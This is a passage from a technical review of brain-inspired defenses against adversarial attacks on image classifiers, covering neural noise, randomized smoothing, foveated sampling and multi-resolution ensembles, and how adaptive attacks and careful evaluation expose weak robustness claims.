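| Non-brain targets that depend on the picture | Li and colleagues, with VGG19 features; *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* |
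| Picture-based targets matched in spectrum, dimension and noise | None of these studies |
| Equal tuning of all targets | Federer and colleagues in part, with three loss weights for each |
| AutoAttack | Shao and colleagues |

The shuffled controls in the fMRI study gained almost nothing, but this may be only weak evidence against a generic effect, because Shao and colleagues appear to have paired each image with a new random response every time. The best prediction is the average response, which the added layer can output without changing the rest of the network. A fixed shuffled target, like the one in the mouse study, is a stricter control because it gives the network something consistent to learn. The fMRI study's other control, an untrained network's output, does depend on the image, but its spectrum and scale may be very different from the brain's.

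### The case for later visual areas

Supporters of brain data can accept much of this for V1, which is so early in the visual system that its responses to two images could be expected to be about as similar as the images' pixels. Later areas respond similarly to two views of the same object even when few pixels match, and no simple pixel formula reproduces that. Li and colleagues predicted in 2019 that matching higher areas would bring more robustness, and the fMRI results fit that prediction. The EEG results also fit it, though less directly. Robustness was most closely linked to how well the networks predicted electrodes somewhat forward of the earliest visual areas, even though the networks predicted the electrodes over those early areas better.

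Shao and colleagues also compared brain-matched networks with five networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, a standard smoothing method that penalizes large weights. When the brain-matched and weight-decay networks were about equally smooth, the brain-matched ones better resisted adversarial images made for an ordinary network. They also relied more on shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

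This is evidence that brain data do more than smooth a network. It is weaker evidence about white-box attacks. The weight-decay networks represented pictures much as ordinary networks do, which makes attacks transfer between them more easily, but an attacker with the weights doesn't need transfer. A PGD comparison at equal smoothness and clean accuracy would be a better test.

The 2026 frequency experiments give further support. Most of the frequency-trained networks were hardly more similar to the human brain than an ordinary network, and none were nearly as similar as the brain-matched networks. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness comes from how the brain arranges objects, keeping different views of one object close together and easy to separate from other objects. They also note that copying only the coarse features of this arrangement reproduces the pattern of robustness gains.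 If so, the useful part may be simple enough to specify without brain scans.

Better recordings from later areas could strengthen the case, but the data so far are mixed. TO's lead may be partly due to its cleaner signal, and Federer and colleagues found that V4 and IT recordings lowered accuracy, possibly because of poor tuning or because laboratories processed the data differently. Recordings from later areas also need a harder control than pixels. Networks trained only on labels learn to group objects too, so IT or TO recordings would have to beat a matched target from the late layers of an ordinary classifier.

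## Does neural noise add robustness or hide the gradient?

Noise does more to protect a VOneNet than any other part of the simulated cortex. It is also the part most open to the skeptics' objection, because a noisy network gives the attacker a different gradient on every run. Some models of retinal blur also add noise, so the question isn't limited to V1.

### Poisson-like noise

The VOneBlock's noise has a variance equal to the average response, like the spike counts of real neurons. Stronger responses are therefore noisier in absolute terms but steadier in relative terms: an average of 4 spikes typically varies by 2, and an average of 100 by 10. With the conversion between network units and spikes written out, the formula for the noise is

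S = aR + b

noisy response = R + (√S / a) · z

Here R is the filter's response, S is the expected spike count and z is the normal random draw. The default settings are a = 0.35 and b = 0.07. Because b represents spontaneous firing, a neuron is noisy even when its filter response is zero. A response of 1 has noise with a standard deviation of 1.85, nearly twice the signal, while a response of 10 has noise with a standard deviation of 5.4, about half the signal.

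This noise also disturbs the gradient directly. Dapello and colleagues draw z separately, so an attacker can differentiate the formula with z held fixed. The derivative of the noisy response with respect to R is then 1 + z/(2√S), which is negative whenever z falls below −2√S. That happens in about 30% of draws for a neuron near its spontaneous rate, and in about 13% at the average response of 0.324 spikes. With Gaussian noise of constant size, the derivative is always 1. Yet *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* found a VOneNet with constant noise only marginally less robust, so these sign reversals can't explain much of the protection. Noise may still confuse an attacker by changing how the later layers respond.

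### Noise in training and noise in use

Training with noise can make a network more robust without hiding its gradients. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a linear classifier's decision boundary, and training adds noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary matters, so the classifier gets the noisy image wrong with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. This probability is 16% at a distance of σ and 2.3% at 2σ. To keep errors rare, training has to move the boundary a couple of standard deviations away from most images, and the boundary stays there when the noise is turned off.

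The same calculation suggests why noise helps much less against large perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. For a 2σ margin to be that wide, pixel noise would need a standard deviation of 0.87 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, which would overwhelm the image. Noise inside a network isn't subject to exactly this limit, but it involves the same tradeoff between masking the attack and preserving the image.

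Choosing the direction of the noise could ease that conflict. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how attacks shifted the activity in one layer of a small CNN, then added noise that varied most in the same directions. They retrained the later layers on clean pictures of clothing. They reason that such noise widens the margin where attacks push, without blurring the differences between classes. With noise in the second layer and an attack budget of 0.10, the network kept 54% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 26% for equally strong noise without this structure. The structure helped much less against the gradient-free Square Attack, and only at the largest budgets, so some of the 28-point difference may come from a less useful gradient rather than a wider margin.

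Noise during use has two effects that are hard to tell apart. The attacker must find a single change to the input that works for most random draws of the noise, which is a real obstacle, but the noise also makes the gradients used to find that change unreliable. Switching the noise off after training at least shows how much robustness the network itself has learned. The VOneNet kept over half of its robustness gain with the noise off. The geometry study found the same pattern in a network that identifies spoken words from the output of a simulated cochlea. Noise during training alone made the network more robust, and keeping the noise on during use added more, bringing it close to an adversarially trained version.

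*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the opposite result. It freezes an adversarially trained network, adds noise to the input, and trains small extra functions placed before the network's activations. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original network had 47.0% accuracy and the noisy one had 70.0%, or 76.1% with an added image filter. Without the noise or the filter, the altered network had only 37.4%, so the gain can't come from wider margins.

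Ye and colleagues argue that a randomized classifier only needs to be right on most draws, and they also report high accuracy under adaptive and gradient-free attacks. But the unfiltered version lost accuracy as the attacker averaged more gradients. The design also resembles the front end from Boytsov's group, whose high AutoAttack score collapsed under a simple adaptive attack. The 76% figure is high for a fairly small network, and other teams need to test it with their own attacks before anyone relies on it.

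### Clouds that overlap

The geometry study offers an explanation for why noise protects a network in use. If a noisy network processes the same image many times, its responses form a cloud instead of a single point. Its responses to an attacked version form another cloud. When the two clouds overlap almost completely, a single response carries little information about whether the image was clean or attacked, so the later layers tend to treat both alike.

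How much the two clouds of responses overlap depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise. If both clouds are Gaussian with equal noise σ and their centers are a distance d apart, the best possible guess about which cloud a response came from is right with probability Φ(d/2σ). This probability is 60% for a shift of half a standard deviation and 98% for a shift of four.

The researchers tested the idea by training a linear classifier to separate responses to clean and attacked versions of the same image. The classifier did poorly when the attack was small and improved as the attack grew and the networks began to fail. Adversarially trained networks keep the responses to slightly altered images close together from layer to layer. A VOneNet lets them spread out, but its responses to clean images are spread out too.

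More noise hides larger attacks, but it also makes the network's responses to different classes overlap. In a small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The speech network worked best with noise about as strong as the average signal.

For the large VOneNet, clouds that overlap in the researchers' test may be easy to separate in the full network, because a shift that is invisible in one neuron can be obvious across many. The noise is independent across the VOneBlock's 1.6 million neurons, so if an attack shifts each by a hundredth of its standard deviation, the centers of the clouds are nearly 13 standard deviations apart. Before testing for overlap, they compressed the activity to 5,000 random combinations, which in this example would shrink the separation to 0.7. The later layers don't necessarily use the combination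 of neurons that best separates the clouds, but an attacker will look for changes that those layers do respond to.

### The V1 model at 8/255

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Jingtong Su and Julia Kempe replaced the first layer of a small three-layer CNN with the VOneBlock. They tested it at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, which is 32 times the weaker L∞ budget in the original VOneNet tests. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of 2/255 and averaged ten gradients at each step.

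They also tried a wavelet scattering transform, which comes from mathematics and signal processing and needs no brain data. It applies small wave-like filters of several sizes and orientations, measures the strength of each response, and averages it over a neighborhood. They then added Gaussian noise of constant size to the output.

| First stage | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
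| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters with V1 noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 model's 9.5% accuracy under PGD is about what random guessing would score, but an undefended network usually scores zero against an attack of this strength. Su and Kempe call the robustness slight but genuine. It requires both the filters and the noise, since accuracy was below 1% with either alone. This agrees with the original finding that the two reinforce each other.

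Their experiments with other kinds of noise show that the V1 model needs a lot of noise, but they don't settle whether it must be Poisson-like, because the alternatives were also weaker. Constant Gaussian noise left the model with almost no accuracy under PGD, and the team concluded that noise that grows with the response seems indispensable. But the strongest constant noise they tried on it had a standard deviation of 0.35, while by the formula above even a silent neuron in the standard VOneBlock has noise of 0.76. In another test, removing the conversion to spikes left 0.7% accuracy, but it also reduced the noise from 1.85 to 1 for a response of 1 and from 0.76 to zero for a silent neuron. The geometry study made its constant noise about as strong as the average response and found little difference.

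The wavelets clearly beat the VOneBlock, but noise of 0.2 lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 46.1%. With noise of 0.1, the wavelet network was close to the adversarially trained one on clean images but almost 11 points behind it under PGD. The wavelets also resemble Gabor filters, so the title's contrast between physics and neuroscience is weaker than it sounds. Averaging may be a bigger difference. The scattering transform reduces an image to 15,552 values, compared with 524,288 for the VOneBlock, and discards much of the fine detail. That would fit the view that smoothing produces the robustness, though the experiments don't isolate the effect of smoothing.

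### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

The V1 model scored 27.6% under AutoAttack and 9.5% under PGD, even though AutoAttack should be the harder test. It was slightly more robust than the adversarially trained model under AutoAttack but far less robust under PGD.

Noise is almost certainly why some networks in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys* had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. Across all the experiments, this happened with each of the 14 noisy networks, while the four without noise all had lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The team used AutoAttack's version for randomized networks, which averages gradients. According to Ye and colleagues, this version runs only two forms of Auto-PGD, so it leaves out Square Attack.

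Su and Kempe don't explain the reversal, but it may come from how Auto-PGD works. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops improving and returns to the best point it has found. In a noisy network, random variation can make a mediocre point look like the best so far, so the attack seems to stop making progress. It may then shorten its steps too early or return to the wrong point. Plain PGD doesn't use the loss values to change its step size or return to earlier points, so it keeps moving.

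Whatever the exact cause, the V1 model's robust accuracy is at most the lower score, 9.5%. Evaluators of noisy networks should report each attack separately, because a good score under AutoAttack alone is weak evidence of robustness, even with gradient averaging turned on.

### How many gradients to average

The error in an averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so if the noise doubles, an attacker needs four times as many draws for the same accuracy. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the true gradient for a pixel value is 1 and each draw adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the average of K draws has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−√K/s).

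| Noise s | Wrong signs, 1 draw | Wrong signs, 10 draws | Draws needed for 2.3% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 3 | 37% | 15% | 36 |
| 10 | 46% | 38% | 400 |

The last column is 4s², so doubling the noise quadruples the number of gradients the attacker needs. At s = 10, a 64-step attack would need 25,600 gradients per image, or 128 million for a test on 5,000 images. With the usual ten draws per step, the attacker would move more than a third of the pixels in the wrong direction.

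In a real attack, somewhat fewer draws are enough, because each PGD step uses fresh noise and some of the errors cancel across steps. That may be why going from 10 to 128 gradients lowered the original VOneNet's accuracy by only a few points. An evaluator can estimate s in advance by comparing gradients from two draws. If the noise is independent, their cosine similarity is roughly 1/(1 + s²). A similarity of 0.1 means s is about 3 and calls for 36 draws, while 0.01 means s is about 10 and calls for 400. The gradients in DIGN are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that a modest number of draws won't be enough.

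If an attack doesn't average gradients, it can hide a loss of robustness caused by the noise. Popovic and colleagues showed this with a defense that adds noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be, which they used as a counterexample to the usual obfuscation checklist. They compared 16 versions of it, in a CNN and a transformer, with the same networks without noise. The noise seemed to help in every case against ordinary PGD, but when the attack averaged gradients, every noisy version was less robust than its noise-free counterpart.

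These networks were also adversarially trained, and the noise may have hurt them by weakening the attacks used in that training. Their clean accuracy rose, in one case from 78.1% to 82.0%, as expected from milder adversarial training.

Averaging over noise draws is sometimes not enough either, because the loss surface can also be rugged, as it was for k-winners-take-all. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) therefore also averaged over slightly shifted copies of the image. Against the same noise defense on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD left 50.6% accuracy. Averaging 16 noise draws at one point left 49.1%, averaging one draw at each of 16 nearby points left 48.7%, and combining the two left 34.8%. The combined attack used 256 gradients per step instead of 16, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Still,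 an attacker who tried only the 16 noise draws would have concluded that the noise was hiding almost nothing.

### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

In one case, randomized smoothing, noise gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the class with the most votes. If the vote is too close, it can return no class.

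The linear classifier shows where the guarantee comes from. An image at distance d from the boundary keeps its label in a share p = Φ(d/σ) of the noisy copies. Turning this around gives the distance from the vote alone:

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this holds for any classifier, because a straight boundary is the worst case. If the classifier assigns a share p of all possible noisy copies to one class, no change to the input with an L2 size below r can alter which class wins the vote. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, r is 0.58, which is more than RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

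The true share p is unknown, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 100 copies all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 93%, which gives a radius of 0.37. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 0.62. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct.

Guaranteeing robustness to larger perturbations is much harder. An L∞ change of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, a guarantee at that distance would require the classifier to fail on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. With σ = 1, it would need to be right on 96% of copies, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the whole brightness range.

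A VOneNet has no such guarantee. Its noise is added after the filters and varies in strength with the image, and its prediction comes from a single run instead of a vote across runs.

The proof also requires noise that the attacker can't predict. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) instead used the same noise patterns for every image. This voids the guarantee, but with five or more noisy copies of each image, the fixed version withstood PGD about as well as the random one. They conclude that the practical robustness comes from combining the model's answers on these copies rather than from unpredictability.

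Fresh noise even gives an attacker extra chances, because submitting the same image again can produce a different answer. If a network gets an attacked image right on 90% of runs, it gets it right twenty times in a row only 12% of the time. Voting reduces this problem, but Lucas and colleagues found that the random version still did worse than the fixed one against repeated attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. They recommend also testing any proposed random defense with its noise fixed. This makes the attacker's gradients exact, and the evaluator can check them by searching a small slice of the space around an image point by point.

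## Does foveated sampling resist attacks designed for it?

Eye movements, like noise, make two looks at the same picture differ. The fovea takes in less than 1% of the visual field, according to *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023). Everything else looks blurrier and less colorful until the eyes move to it. Researchers call this uneven sampling *foveation* and each point of gaze a *fixation*. An ordinary network receives the whole picture at full resolution, so every pixel the attacker changes can affect its output. A foveated network discards much of the fine detail that attacks rely on, and it discards different detail at each fixation. Foveation still helps against very small changes when attackers take it into account, but far less than adversarial training does.

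### Four ways to imitate the retina

Pramod and Deza (2026), in *Foveation*, a review that argues for the idea, trace warped and blurred sampling to the 1990s and texture models to the early 2010s. Cropping is simpler still. Each method leaves the attacker a different kind of control:

- *Cropping.* The system cuts out a region around the fixation and resizes it to fit the network's input. Changes outside the crop do nothing. Those inside it reach the network at a new scale and position, but the attacker still controls every pixel there.
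- *Warped sampling.* The system reads the image densely near the fixation and sparsely farther out. In the log-polar version, the sample points lie on rings at equal steps of ρ = ln √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²), where (x₀, y₀) is the fixation. If each ring is 10% wider than the last, neighboring rings are 1 pixel apart at a distance of 10 pixels and 10 pixels apart at a distance of 100. Most peripheral pixels then go unread, but an attacker who knows the fixation can still move every sampled value by the full ε.
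- *Blur.* Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, over an area that grows with distance from the fixation. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10.9 pixels keeps 0.3% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, but 39% of one that repeats every 50.
- *Texture.* A program redraws the periphery so that each patch keeps its texture statistics but not the exact arrangement of its pixels. This imitates crowding, the jumbling of detail in peripheral vision. The attacker can no longer place individual pixels there and can only shift the statistics.

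Most of these systems process the image from several fixation points and average the class scores, so a single change to the image has to work at every point.

### Attacks that miss the crop

In an early test, *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) searched for the smallest changes that fooled three ImageNet networks, then cropped the altered images. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. For the VGG network, the attack cut accuracy from 85.4% to 0.6%. Cropping to boxes that people had drawn around the objects raised it to 82.6%, and crops chosen by a saliency model, which predicts where people will look, raised it to 81.6%.

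Their explanation is that the networks had learned to recognize objects at many positions and scales but had not been trained to respond consistently to a perturbation that moves or changes size. This is plausible, but the test was easy because it used the smallest changes that fooled the network. Such a change is only just large enough to cause a wrong answer, so almost any disturbance can undo it. When the team instead used changes of a fixed, nearly invisible size, cropping gained 30 to 40 points.

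Luo's group also attacked the crop itself, which cut VGG's accuracy to 3.1%. Shifting the crop slightly at random raised accuracy to 81.5%. They concluded that a defender can always switch to a crop the attacker didn't plan for. But an attacker can plan for many crops at once by averaging gradients over them, as EOT does. Kiritani and Ono (2020) make this objection in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks*, citing the work behind the 3D-printed turtle.

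### Warped sampling against a direct attack

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) tests two models with attacks that go through the sampling step. The retinal model resamples the image unevenly around a fixation point. The cortical model takes four crops around that point, 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 by 40, and processes each in its own branch of the network. Both models use five fixed fixation points, at the center and toward the four corners, and the attacker knew all of them. Most tests used PGD with only five steps, but the improvement in robustness changed little with 20.

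The gains ranged from zero to about 30 points for L∞ changes of up to 0.02, or about 5/255, and vanished for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, both models did worse than an adversarially trained network and had almost no accuracy for changes of 0.05. The retinal model still kept its clean accuracy, scoring 62.9% on ImageNet compared with 61.3% for an ordinary network that averaged five crops.

The team checked for obfuscated gradients and found none of the usual signs. PGD was more effective than one-step, transferred and boundary attacks, and an unlimited attack drove accuracy to zero. They also tested which parts of each model improved robustness. Resampling the image evenly made the network easier to fool, so the retinal model's benefit must come from sampling unevenly, not from losing pixels. Shrinking the image with a blur gave part of the cortical model's gain, while splitting an ordinary network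 into branches gave none.

Kiritani and Ono's log-polar network takes ten glimpses of a picture. A "what" pathway identifies the object, and a "where" pathway picks the next fixation with some randomness. They attacked the network with perturbations of size 2/255, using both 300-step PGD and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs for many slightly altered copies of the picture.

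| Attack | Image size | Correct before the attack | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 224 pixels | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| SPSA | Original | 58.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD | 224 pixels | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | Original | 55.9% | 29.0% |

The 29% accuracy is probably too high. Kiritani and Ono computed the PGD gradient through the "what" pathway alone, so the attack wasn't optimized to change where the network looked. The fixations also varied from run to run, and their reported settings don't include averaging over them, although 300 steps with fresh glimpses would cancel some of that randomness. Even so, PGD reduced accuracy to 6.2% at the standard image size.

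### R-Blur

Shah and Raj built the most thoroughly tested of these defenses, R-Blur. It processes an image in five steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise, to imitate the variable firing of photoreceptors.
2. It makes a color copy and a gray copy of the noisy image.
3. It measures each pixel's distance from the fixation as e = max(|x − x₀|, |y − y₀|)/W, where W is the width of the visual field, and looks up the acuity of color and gray vision at that distance. Using the larger of the two offsets makes the zones square, which speeds up the computation.
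4. It blurs each copy with a standard deviation of 0.05 · W · (1 − acuity), up to 10.9 pixels.
5. It mixes the two copies, weighting each by its acuity, so the picture fades toward gray away from the fixation.

During training, the fixation point is random. At test time, DeepGaze-III, a model of human gaze, picks five fixation points per image, and the network averages its class scores over them.

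The researchers attacked with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, using L∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.008 (about half a brightness step to two steps) and comparable L2 budgets. They removed the randomness by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image. Using 50 steps lowered accuracy by only another 0.1 points, averaging ten gradients made no difference, and replacing R-Blur's gradient with a simple approximation weakened the attack. These results are good evidence that the gradients are usable. The table shows their results on ImageNet, including a control that averages an ordinary network's scores over five shifted, rotated and sheared copies of the image.

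| Network | Clean | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Five shifted and rotated copies | 68.3% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Warped sampling, from Reddy and colleagues | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training at 0.008 | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur resisted attacks better than the other biological defenses, but it lost almost ten points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training lost slightly less clean accuracy and kept two and a half times as much accuracy under attack, so on ImageNet R-Blur beats it only on corrupted images. The largest L∞ budget in this test was half of RobustBench's 4/255. Warped sampling barely beat the control, which suggests most of its small benefit here came from averaging several views.

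Shah and Raj tested which parts of R-Blur matter by removing them one at a time and attacking with perturbations of size 0.008 on Ecoset-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The complete defense kept about 45% accuracy, while an ordinary network kept almost none. Noise during training contributed the most, followed by the uneven blur and then the use of several fixations. Fading the colors helped slightly.

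The noise result makes R-Blur look partly like another noise defense, but two other results complicate that reading. A uniform blur of 10.5 pixels helped very little, so the unevenness seems to matter. Relative to image width, this blur is exactly as strong as the uniform 1.5-pixel blur that made CIFAR-10 networks noticeably harder to fool, so the benefit of uniform blurring may not carry over to larger images. The exact strength of the uneven blur, however, mattered little. Lowering the factor in step 4 from 0.05 to as little as 0.01, which gives a blur of roughly two pixels at most, had no significant effect on robustness.

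Shah and Raj also certified R-Blur with randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 images. They compared it with a network trained only on noisy images, with training noise of 0.125 for both. When the test noise was also 0.125, which can certify a radius of up to about 0.5, the comparison network was slightly ahead. When the test noise was 0.25, R-Blur was more than ten points ahead on ImageNet at a radius of about 1. A version of R-Blur trained without noise reached over half the certified accuracy of the version trained with it.

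This is the best evidence that the blur itself adds robustness, because no attack can overturn a certificate. But the certificate covers only very small changes. A radius of 1 amounts to about two-thirds of a brightness step per value. The certificate also applies to the vote over 100,000 copies with fixations set in advance, not to the faster system the researchers attacked.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

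*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a much stronger claim. Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps, and larger movements bring an object into view at different levels of blur and color. The brain therefore receives a stream of varied images, while a network usually classifies a single sharp one. The method imitates this stream by shrinking each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarging the copies again, and stacking them with the original. It adds noise, random shifts and small changes of contrast and color to each copy. The network then classifies the whole stack at once.

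They also noticed that an attack on the final layer leaves most earlier layers unaffected. When an altered picture of a dog makes the network classify it as a car, a simple classifier attached to a middle layer usually still classifies it as a dog. They therefore combine the scores from many layers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then takes each class's highest score across the layers and subtracts it from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is the third-highest of its resulting values, or the median when the rule combines equally good networks.

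An example with the median shows why one fooled layer can't decide the outcome. Suppose three layers score cat and dog at (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and the attacker has fooled only the last. A plain average gives cat 3 and dog 8.7, so dog wins. After the first subtraction, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The highest value for each class is now 0, so the second subtraction changes nothing. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so cat wins.

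Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They tested with the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks. The best leaderboard entries they listed scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Attacks on their network also tended to produce recognizable features of the target class instead of apparent noise, which they took as a further sign of robustness.

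*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) then tested the defense with an adaptive attack. The team included the designers of AutoAttack, along with Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini from the survey of thirteen broken defenses. They trained single networks with the official code and confirmed that AutoAttack gave high robustness scores. But when they modified the classifier so that every image had to have an adversarial example, the original attack found only 60% of these examples. They also mapped the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the randomness fixed.

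Zhang and colleagues targeted both the noise and CrossMax. CrossMax takes each class's final score from a single layer, and small changes to the image can switch which layer it uses. This is probably why its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial images for that simpler network, and tested them on the full defense. They then averaged up to 100 gradients per step to cancel the noise, took more steps, and changed the loss.

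| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the network misclassified at most 52% of images under AutoAttack and over 85% under the adaptive attack. It misclassifies about 36% without any attack, so the adaptive attack caused about three times as many additional errors as AutoAttack. Some robustness remains, since an undefended network usually classifies no images correctly under perturbations this large.

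Because of a bug, the original evaluation measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output. This allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget and made the defense look weaker than it is. Fort found the error, and the figures above are corrected. They don't cover Fort and Lakshminarayanan's larger and adversarially trained versions of the defense, which were not public.

### The supporters' case in 2026

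In their review, Pramod and Deza argue that the fovea has a function in vision and isn't an accident of evolution. One function they propose is *biological regularization*. A visual system that learns from many differently degraded views may avoid relying on fine texture, which might be why people are hard to fool with adversarial images. They list this as an open hypothesis. Much of the evidence they cite on attacks comes from Luo's and Reddy's groups.

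The review also covers texture-based models, which Deza has worked on. In one study, foveated systems classified distorted scenes better than matched systems without foveation. In another, from 2021, Jonathan Gant, Andrzej Banburski and Deza found that foveation affected robustness differently for scenes and objects. Shah and Raj report that Gant's network kept 40% accuracy under five-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.005, a little over one brightness level. Five-step PGD is a weak attack, so that figure may be too high.

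Anne Harrington and Deza showed people images from a texture model of peripheral vision and images generated from adversarially trained networks, and people made the same type of recognition errors with both. This suggests that adversarial training leads a network to keep and discard roughly the same information as peripheral vision does, which would give adversarial training an unintended biological justification. But the resemblance doesn't show that adding a periphery makes a network robust. Harrington and another group later trained networks on texture-based images, which improved object detection but not classification. Those networks were also more robust to geometric distortions than to noise-like ones, and most adversarial changes look like noise.

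Work on newer foveated interfaces has so far added little evidence about attacks. Pramod and Deza mention Fovi (2026), an interface for deep vision models, only as a current use of log-polar mapping. They discuss foveation in vision-language models mainly as a way to make good use of a limited number of pixels.

### Transformers that choose where to look

Foveation suits vision transformers because they already divide a picture into patches. FoveaTer, an early foveated transformer, uses the attention weights of its last layer to choose each new fixation. Pramod and Deza say it is more robust to adversarial attacks than an ordinary transformer, but they don't specify which attack.

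*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that represents every patch at three scales, then selects in each block which patches to process and which to pass on unchanged. Unlike a retina, it represents all locations in the same detail, including those away from the fixations. Setting a target of processing half the patches reduced computation by about a third.

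They report a 27% relative gain in adversarial accuracy over DeiT, a standard transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. That figure averages very different tests, including one-step attacks and random noise. The ten-step attacks at 8/255 are more informative.

| Attack | DeiT | All patches | Half of patches | A fifth of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 84.5% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 16.6% |
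| Auto-PGD | 8.9% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 10.3% | 9.6% | 22.0% | 54.6% |

The momentum attack is simpler than Auto-PGD, yet it lowered accuracy far more with the same budget and number of steps. The same happened with the ordinary transformer, so ten steps of Auto-PGD were probably too few. Either way, the half-patch network's accuracy at 8/255 is at most 3.1%.

The version that processes a fifth of the patches looks much better, but the attack had a weakness that would matter most there. The network processes a patch if one score exceeds another, and this yes-or-no choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker couldn't use the gradient to change which patches the network used. Akkaya and colleagues used a smooth version of the choice in training but not in their attacks. An adaptive attacker would use it in the attack too. Until someone tests that,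 the 16.6% could reflect either less exposure to the attacker's changes or a poor gradient in the attack.

### Attacking the gaze

The information an attacker needs depends on how the system chooses its fixations. If they are fixed, as in Reddy's tests, the attacker computes the gradient of the averaged scores. If they are random or secret, the attacker has to find a change that works from most places the system might look. Keeping them secret adds little to that difficulty. In one experiment, Shah and Raj covered an image with a grid of 49 fixations, and an attacker could average the gradient over all 49 at every step, about half as many gradients as Zhang's group used against the multi-resolution ensemble. Random fixations, like fresh noise, also give the attacker another chance each time the system looks at the image.

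Even an attacker who knows every fixation must fool several views at once, which is still a real obstacle. Reddy's results with five views give a rough idea of how much this helps, since the gains appeared only at small budgets.

Choosing fixations based on the image creates another weakness, which these studies barely tested. Luo's group found that their saliency maps hardly changed under attack, but noted that the attacks targeted recognition, not saliency. Kiritani and Ono's PGD attack left out the pathway that selects fixations. Shah and Raj computed the fixations on the clean images and held them constant during the attack.

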